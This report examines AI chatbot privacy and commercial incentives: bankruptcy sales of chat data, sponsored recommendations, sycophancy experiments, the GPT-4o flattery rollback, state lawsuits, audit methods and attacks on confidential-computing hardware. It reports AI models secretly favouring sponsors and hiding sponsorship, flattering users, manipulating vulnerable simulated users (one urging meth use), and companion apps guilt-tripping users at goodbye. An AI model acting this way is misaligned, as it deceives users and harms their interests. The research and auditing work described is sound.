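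Governments usually ask for far fewer people's data. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user information or content and disclosed data from 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, so this was roughly one account in 2.3 million. The number has probably grown since, and OpenAI publishes new figures every six months. This average is a poor guide to any particular firm's risk. A law firm that defends people under criminal investigation is much more likely to attract a request than a teenager asking for help with homework.

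A provider's terms can even affect whether a conversation stays out of court. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that it did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. The defendant had used the chatbot without instructions from a lawyer, so the ruling doesn't settle whether privilege covers a law firm's own prompts. The firm should still tell its clients not to discuss their cases with a consumer chatbot.

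### Character.AI's chats at auction

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that present themselves as therapists and doctors. Many users told these characters about their relationships, mental health and suicidal thoughts. At least seven families of users who had died by suicide or suffered mental harm sued the company. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision, and set out to sell its assets. At the time, its users numbered about 12 million a month and spent an average of two hours a day on the service.

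When consumer groups tested a therapist character before the bankruptcy, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The company's privacy policy included the words "we do not sell personal information", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports from the California attorney general's account. But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal data if the business was sold.

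These two terms may be legally compatible, because California's privacy law generally doesn't count a transfer of customers' data as a sale if the buyer takes over the business in a merger or bankruptcy. But few users would have understood the promise not to sell their data as allowing such a transfer.

The timing of the policy matters too, because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data by companies whose policy, on the day they file, forbids transferring it to outsiders. They can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert. Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office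 called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes.

The bankruptcy office, 39 states and Washington, D.C. also asked for an ombudsman. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 18 November, however, the court had ordered an independent review. Nguyen (2026) announced the review on behalf of Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

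On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered in Delaware the day before, to make the opening bid. The new company offered $10 million for the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' data. The signed contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI made promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks, but these would expire when the sale closed. The contract included no commitment from the buyer about privacy after that.

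Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding only if the company named the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale of Character.AI users' chats. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million held by people registered as minors. It also included network addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling sensitive chats or chats that users had written as minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). They also warned that the buyer would not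 have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December, but with a much higher bid and different terms. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Adult users' chats will move to the new owner so that those users can keep using their accounts, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The judge still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for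 7 and 8 December.

The attorneys general had asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data, so they seem to have won part of what they wanted. The exclusion may still miss many chats that children wrote. A user who wrote to a therapist character at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, and so does a child who gave a false age. Character.AI's announcement said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards but listed no limits on how the buyer could use adults' chats.

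Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer, which seems fair, since Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running. If the service closed instead, users would lose characters and conversations that some of them value. The bid is about $1.70 for each remaining American account, including the brand, the apps and the models. A buyer could plausibly earn that back from subscriptions without reselling any chats.

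A court can approve a sale that protects users better. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its co-founder and a research institute won the auction with a $305 million bid and agreed to new limits on using customers' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). For Character.AI, the ombudsman's advice and the judge's order will matter more than the old privacy policy. Users who don't want their chats to move can ask for deletion before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

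This kind of risk may be greater at a small provider than at a hyperscaler, because Google is far less likely than a start-up to go bankrupt and auction its users' conversations. A firm that leaves a large provider to avoid concentrated power should therefore consider how long the small one is likely to survive.

### What a business can negotiate

Consumers can accept the standard terms or switch providers, but switching achieves little if every large developer has the same default. Businesses usually get better terms without asking. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy by default. However, the terms depend on the type of contract rather than on payment, since someone who pays for a personal ChatGPT subscription still gets consumer terms.

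A bank with 50,000 employees might negotiate every line of its contract. The law firm, with 200, will probably have to choose among standard business terms, but it can still ask for a few additions:

- The provider deletes conversations after a fixed number of days, including copies held by its suppliers.
- It tells the firm about any legal demand for the firm's data before it complies, unless the law forbids this.
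- The firm owns its prompts and the answers, and the provider must return or delete them before any sale of the business.

The ownership clause would give the firm a much stronger argument than Character.AI's users have, because a bankrupt company can sell only what it owns. A bankruptcy judge might still have to decide what the clause means, so a short retention period is better protection.

These terms don't cover a junior lawyer who pastes the takeover contract into a personal account at home. That copy falls under consumer terms, and the firm may never know it exists. An approved assistant that lawyers like using may prevent more of these uploads than a strict ban would.

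### If nobody could break in

Even a provider with perfect security could train on consumers' chats, let contractors read some of them and use them to choose advertisements. It could also later lengthen its retention period or transfer its records to a new owner. These practices can affect millions of people in an ordinary year, whereas a serious breach might never happen, but they often do less harm to each person than a breach would. Most users would probably rather see an advertisement based on their chats than have a criminal read them.

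Providers have many of these powers because they hold readable conversations under terms they wrote themselves. Stronger encryption against thieves doesn't limit these powers if the provider has the key, but laws, contracts and storing less data can.

If the law firm ran a model in its own office, the provider would no longer have power over the conversations, but a judge could still order the firm to preserve the logs on its server if a client sued. That order would cover only one firm's records, while the one in the New York Times case covered the chats of hundreds of millions of people.

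## Testing whether revenue changes what a chatbot says

A provider could keep every promise about the law firm's data and still give the firm's lawyers worse answers, if those answers brought in more revenue. Critics of centralised AI expect this because the companies behind the largest chatbots have to pay for enormous amounts of compute. To support the criticism, they need evidence that revenue changes answers and that a market of more, smaller companies would give better ones.

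### When a worse answer pays

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways. One answer is worth 10 to the user and earns the company nothing. The other is worth 8 to the user and earns the company 3, perhaps as a commission. The company picks the answer with the highest

user value + k × revenue,

where k is the weight it gives to revenue. The better answer scores 10 whatever k is, and the paid one scores 8 + 3k. The company therefore gives the worse answer once k exceeds two thirds.

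If engineers train a model on a signal that tends to rise with revenue, such as how often users come back, the model may learn to favour profitable answers even if nobody chose k deliberately.

The risk of losing users is the main thing that keeps k low. Suppose the commission is 30 cents, a typical user will bring in $50 of future profit, and the worse answer makes one user in 100 leave. Giving the worse answer then earns the company 30 cents but loses it 50 cents on average, so the honest answer is more profitable. If only one user in 500 leaves, the average loss falls to 10 cents and the worse answer becomes more profitable. With each unit of revenue worth 10 cents, k rises from 0.4 to 2.

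Fewer users leave when switching is hard. A chatbot that has stored a year of notes about someone's work, family and writing style gives more useful answers than a new one, and people also get used to its habits. Changing assistants would cost the law firm $80,000 if it had to retrain 200 people for two hours each, at $200 an hour. With a rival worth $30,000 a year more, the firm would need almost three years to recoup that, so its current vendor could let its product get somewhat worse without losing the contract. The firm could leave more easily if it kept its standard clauses and instructions in its own files as well as in the assistant.

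Users also have to notice that an answer is worse before they can leave because of it. If they can't tell, k can be high even when switching is free.

### How the main chatbots earn money

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business contracts, use of its API and, since 9 February 2026, advertising. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says adverts appear for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive personal plans and all business plans have no adverts. People on the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

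OpenAI's advertising has grown quickly. By the end of August it was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, and it was available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Advertising is still a small part of the business, which took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. It brings in less than a dollar a year for each of OpenAI's more than one billion weekly users, although many of them see no adverts. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI would lose money if more intrusive advertising drove away many people who might have subscribed.

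That could change if advertisers push for better results. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT adverts weren't getting results. The easiest way to improve those results might be to bring the adverts closer to the answer.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence answers, that it would label adverts clearly and that it would always offer an option without them. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In the first tests, adverts appeared below the answer, and OpenAI kept them away from topics such as health and politics. The conversation does influence which adverts appear, however. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And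 Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers.

In March OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that answers have stayed the same, because people may go on trusting a chatbot whose answers have changed.

Its rivals have made different choices about adverts. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of them. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for adverts in its Gemini app, though Google already showed them in the AI summaries above its search results. Microsoft has put adverts in its chatbot since 2023, and Meta uses conversations to target adverts elsewhere. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which is much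 closer to selling the answer. Any of these policies could change, so a buyer should check the current ones.

### A sponsor in the instructions

A chatbot's operator could favour a sponsor by adding a sentence to the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models responded to such a sentence. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. A user asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much.

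Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula much like the one above, with separate weights for the user's benefit and the company's. A hint from the operator was enough to give most models a strong initial preference for the sponsored flight, which they adjusted more for the user's finances than for the company's profit. Varying the commission from 1% to 20% made little consistent difference. Telling a model to serve only the customer usually made it recommend the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more.

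In another experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and wanted to book. The researchers found no false claims about prices, flight times or stops, so a regulator who checked only for false statements would have passed every model. But when a model brought up the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended the sponsored flight less often than most in the first experiment, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

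In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The team also told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. The OpenAI models named such a lender or loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The team counted keywords, so these figures include some replies that warned against the loan, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that these were rare.

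Users could protect themselves surprisingly well by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. When they did, the open-weight models picked the sponsored flight only 1% of the time and the OpenAI models never did. The table showed the two prices side by side. It would help less if the chatbot left out the best option, or if the user was choosing among loans that were all bad.

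The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so their results are not evidence that ChatGPT or any other product has such a sentence in its system prompt. They showed that most models will favour a sponsor if the operator asks, which leaves users relying on the operator not to ask. Advertisers may also reach a model through the outside tools it consults, which *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines. A developer's promise about its own adverts might not cover adverts that arrive this way.

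### Whether people notice

A model's recommendation matters only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which.

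| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

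Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, and the difference from the search page could have been due to chance. Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Labels helped people recognise the promotion, but the share choosing a sponsored book only fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant.

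Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, though most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so the experiment measured how far a chatbot can redirect choices but not how much harm this does. The stakes were also low because the e-books were free, and the same persuasion could do much more harm when someone is choosing a loan or a lawyer. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the same concern about politics and cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

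OpenAI's stated design is closest to the second row of the table, because the advert is separate and no one tells the model to sell it. If OpenAI keeps to that design, these results are fairly reassuring. They also indicate how much more an advertiser might gain from putting its promotion in the conversation itself.

For an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked adverts for suitable products into its answers. They tested it on 179 people, some of whom saw no adverts. About half of those shown an advertising label did not notice it. When there was no label, people rated the stronger model's answers as more credible and helpful with adverts than without, partly because product links looked like sources. Once they knew about the adverts, many participants called them manipulative.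 One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, placed the same advert at different positions in the same answer and collected 18,576 human judgements on 258 conversations. People generally liked an answer less when its advert was easier to notice. When the advert was labelled "Sponsored", they preferred it nearer the end of the answer. Advertisers therefore have a reason to want positions that users dislike, and a company can make an advert in the middle of an answer more acceptable by hiding the label. This is a good argument for requiring labels by law, even though they did little to stop persuasion in the book experiment.

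### Training a model to please

Even without adverts, a company can earn more by keeping people subscribed or talking to its chatbot. One way to do that is sycophancy, which a model can learn from users' approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small open-weight models to give answers that simulated users, played by another model, approved of. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. One encouraged a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some cases, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

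Those users were artificial, and no developer trains on approval alone. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including actions that involved deceiving or hurting someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict in their own lives. People who talked to a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

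That last result matters most for the revenue claim. If users reward answers that serve them worse, the fear of losing customers no longer keeps k low, and may even raise it. But willingness to return after one experiment doesn't show that users would renew a subscription. Someone who loses a friend after following flattering advice might eventually blame the chatbot.

Companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners, depend heavily on how long people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In 37% of cases the companion answered the goodbye with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of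 curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and some of the tactics also made them more likely to want to quit the app.

A company that counted only messages sent would have judged these farewells a success, but it might have removed them if it had looked at cancellations six months later. The study can't show whether anyone at the companies designed the farewells or whether the models learned them from fiction and romantic messages in their training data. One of the six apps, the wellness app Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a commercial product can do without them.

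### The flattering GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a major product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

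OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. Developers train a chatbot with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Users' stored memories may have made the problem worse in some cases.

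OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of others, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the numbers look good.

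The case confirms on a very large scale what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users. It is weaker evidence about profit, because OpenAI earns nothing directly from a thumbs-up and its review does not mention revenue. But OpenAI's account is the only detailed one, and a company is unlikely to admit that it flattered people for money. The intention may matter less than the method, since a company that releases whichever version users rate higher will tend to release flattering versions whether it wants money or only approval.

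OpenAI reversed the update within days because the flattery was obvious and people mocked it. A version only slightly more flattering than the previous one might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

### Would smaller companies flatter less?

Even if revenue changes some answers, concentration may not be the cause. In a market of 50 equal chatbot companies, each would still need revenue. If users prefer flattery, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a company that refuses to flatter could lose them to one that does, and more competition would then make the problem worse.

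The pattern across companies is the opposite of what a critic who blames concentration would expect. Most of the companion apps with manipulative farewells came from start-ups, not hyperscalers. In the flight experiment, Google's model recommended the sponsored flight much less often than xAI's, although Google is far larger and earns most of its money from advertising. The flight result comes from a single experiment, which measured how models respond to another company's sponsors, not how Google or xAI treats its own users.

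Open-weight models don't solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in the open-weight models they tested as well as in those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the ten open-weight models in the flight experiment followed the sponsor almost as often as OpenAI's did. If the law firm ran an open-weight model on its own server, it would write the system prompt itself, so no sponsor could add anything to it, but any flattery learned in training would remain. The firm could try to train it out, which it couldn't do with most closed models, but few law firms have anyone who knows how.

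How customers pay probably affects what a chatbot says more than the number of companies does. A business will cancel a contract-review assistant if it finds out that the assistant misses dangerous clauses, and programmers can see whether code runs, so accuracy is profitable in these cases. Individual subscribers pay for whatever they value, which may be accuracy for a tax question and sympathy after an argument. The protests that brought GPT-4o back for paying users were partly about its warm manner. Advertisers pay for attention and purchases, but advertising also gives free access to people who could not afford a subscription, and whose realistic alternative may be a weaker chatbot or none.

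Concentration can still make things worse by leaving users without a better alternative. If the only two good chatbots both favoured sponsors, threatening to leave either would achieve little. There is a hint of this in OpenAI's history. PPC Land reports that on 2 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red", ordering staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. Competition seems to have encouraged OpenAI to put quality before advertising for a while, but the adverts arrived ten weeks later.

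Size also determines how many people a slanted answer reaches. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users changed the purchases of 1% of them, it would affect 12 million people. Fifty smaller companies might together do as much harm, but they would be unlikely to all favour the same sponsor in the same week.

A regulator could test the role of concentration more directly by tracking one chatbot as its competition changes. If a strong rival entered some countries a year before others, the regulator could compare how often the older chatbot recommended advertisers in each group of countries, before and after the rival arrived. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for chatbots.

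### What the states allege

American states have made the argument about engagement in lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Florida alleges that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users makes them emotionally dependent and ultimately pushes them to buy premium subscriptions. Florida also alleges, according to Benzinga, that OpenAI benefits from more engagement, more training data and a higher valuation.

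On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demanded records on advertising, sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)).

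Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about the risks. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although the 42-state investigation is much broader.

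OpenAI answers that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It says it will keep improving them with experts, and it wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports the company's claims that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

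Those figures count against the idea that ChatGPT keeps most teenagers hooked, but they don't rule out serious harm to a minority. If 5% of teenagers spent two hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

To prove the claim about motive, the states would need more than examples of flattery. OpenAI has admitted that one update was sycophantic, but it described this as a mistake in its review, while the states allege that the flattery is deliberate. Internal records could help to settle this, especially the results of any tests in which OpenAI gave randomly chosen users a less agreeable version. If those users cancelled more often, and staff cited the cancellations as a reason to reject the version, the states would have strong evidence that revenue had shaped the answers. OpenAI would have a good defence if staff released the less agreeable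 version despite the cancellations.

### How to audit a chatbot

An auditor can test whether revenue changes a chatbot's answers by asking the same question twice and changing only the commercial stake. Wu and colleagues could write the system prompt themselves, but an auditor testing a finished product has to find a difference in that stake that the company has already created.

ChatGPT's free plan makes it possible to test whether adverts affect its answers, because users can turn them off. An auditor could open 200 free accounts, turn adverts off in a random half, and ask all of them the same questions about products that companies advertise on ChatGPT. If the accounts with adverts get answers that recommend advertisers more often, the adverts are influencing the answers. Comparing free accounts with expensive subscriptions would be less reliable, because subscribers may get a different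 model.

A chatbot's answers vary even when revenue has no influence on them, so the auditor needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in how often the chatbot recommends an advertiser, the auditor needs about 1,100 answers from each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% takes about 26,000 from each.

Comparing accounts would not reveal whether OpenAI had trained the model itself to favour advertisers, because the answers would shift equally in both groups. To detect that, the auditor should start asking the questions before a company begins advertising and repeat them every month. If recommendations of that company rise after its campaign starts, while recommendations of similar companies that don't advertise stay flat, the auditor has reason to investigate. Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to advertising. The GPT-4o that Maier and colleagues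 tested recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% implied by the earlier study, probably because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

Errors in audit software can be larger than the effect it is meant to measure. Maier and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, used other models to classify the answers. In their first attempt, some of these judges reached a length limit before giving a verdict, and the sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7% of the time. In another test, the judge was shown the tested model's private reasoning, which named the sponsors, and wrongly marked them as disclosed to the user. Ai and colleagues found that even the most consistent AI judges reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two answers were swapped. People should therefore check a sample by hand, and the auditor should publish the prompts, answers and code.

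The law firm can run smaller tests on its own assistant. To test for flattery, a lawyer could submit the firm's 200 test clauses twice, saying the first time that they wrote the clauses and the second time that a stranger did, and keeping the client the same. If the assistant finds 180 problems when it is told a stranger wrote the clauses but only 150 when it is told the lawyer did, it is probably flattering the lawyer and leaving the client with a less thorough review. Lawyers could then stop telling the assistant who wrote a draft.

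To test whether a commercial stake changes the assistant's answers, the firm could ask it to review a contract from its vendor, first under the vendor's name and then under an invented one. If the stake has no effect, the assistant should find the same risky terms both times. The firm should repeat the test in several new conversations, because the assistant could miss a clause by chance.

A regulator with legal powers could go further by requiring OpenAI to replay a sample of conversations with the advertising system switched on and off, using the same model and the same random choices. If adverts have no influence, the answers should match word for word. The regulator could also ask for every training reward signal and for the measures used to choose which version to release. Those records would reveal an incentive to flatter even if no single answer looked suspicious.

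Audits also need varied test accounts. The models Williams and colleagues trained manipulated the few susceptible users and treated the rest normally. An auditor whose accounts all sound like careful professionals could miss the harm, so some accounts should sound like a lonely teenager, someone in debt or someone who believes strangers are following them.

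## Choosing a way to keep data from the provider

An assistant has to read the takeover contract to review it, but the law firm can limit who else can read it. With zero retention, the provider processes the whole contract but agrees not to store it. If the firm removes the secrets first, the provider sees only the rest. Protected hardware is meant to stop the provider from seeing the data its machines process. If the firm runs a model in its own office, it sends the provider nothing.

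### Promises and placeholders

Zero retention is the easiest choice because it adds little or no cost and doesn't change the model's answers, but the firm has to trust the provider not to store its data.

To remove secrets, software on the firm's own computers can replace the client's name with BUYER before sending the contract, and put the name back when the answer arrives. This works only if the software finds every name. If it catches 99% of names and a contract contains 200, it will miss two on average and has only a 13% chance of catching them all.

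The remaining text may still identify the client, for example by describing a factory, its town and its main product. To check, the firm could give ten cleaned contracts to a lawyer who did not work on them and allow an hour to identify the clients by searching the web. If the lawyer identifies three, this method is too weak for takeovers.

Removing figures makes some answers worse, since a model can't flag a liability cap as too low if both the cap and the price are missing. The firm could instead scale the figures to keep their proportions, for example by setting the price to 100 and the cap to 40.

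### How protected hardware works

A computer can in principle process encrypted data without decrypting it. This is far too slow for AI in practice, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. Today's methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

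Confidential computing is the practical substitute. The processor decrypts the data only inside an isolated area called an enclave. Even the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among its customers, cannot read what is in the enclave. The processor also encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, so an administrator who copies the memory cannot read the data.

The user also needs to know what software is running in the enclave, because it could be a program that copies every prompt. Attestation lets the user's device check this. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The device compares this hash with the hash of a version that experts have been able to examine, and sends nothing if the two differ.

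Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the routing information and sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.
2. Apple's system offers the phone a few servers, without knowing whose request it is.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation against a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove one without detection.
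4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it.
5. A server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the request.

Apple's staff cannot log in to the servers remotely, even during an outage, and only approved measurements can leave them. Apple also publishes the software so that outsiders can look for flaws.

Google's Private AI Compute, which serves Pixel phones, has a similar purpose but verifies servers differently. The phone encrypts its request to a key that Google holds. Google's internal systems use the key on a server's behalf only after they have verified the server's attestation, so the user relies on Google to check the server. Google said in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that it was publishing hashes of the software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later. With only a hash, an outsider can tell that the software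 has changed but not what it does.

Anderson and colleagues spent 100 working days on the review. They concluded that the system protects users' data well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose it by authorising a modified server. They considered this unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware could add a hidden way for data to leave. The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs its own chips. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that runs many of the system's enclaves, and researchers have since found serious flaws in AMD's protections.

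### Attacks on protected hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so the team could match repeated values and work out an Intel attestation key. They could then sign false reports that an ordinary computer was a protected one, and they passed Nvidia's check for protected GPUs while running programs with no protection. When the attack became public in October 2025, Intel (2025) repeated that it does not promise to stop such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position.

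Physical attacks have since become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that makes a server's memory ignore some of what the processor writes. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't check whether data is current. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to forge the attestation of a machine they controlled. An attacker needs control of the server's system software and one short visit to install the device, which a technician could make or a government could order.

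Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. AMD's chips keep a table of who owns each page of memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains how researchers at ETH Zurich attacked this table. In the first attack, Mior, they made AMD's security processor write part of the table to a graphics card they controlled instead of to memory. The server started normally, but part of the real table was never filled in. The researchers could then read a protected machine's memory, and the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine present the attestation of a harmless one. The second attack, Skyfall, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

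Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the server. A cloud operator controls both. AMD did not plan to send server makers the platform update for Mior until December 2026, so some servers are probably still vulnerable. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describe two other attacks on AMD's protections, published earlier in the year.

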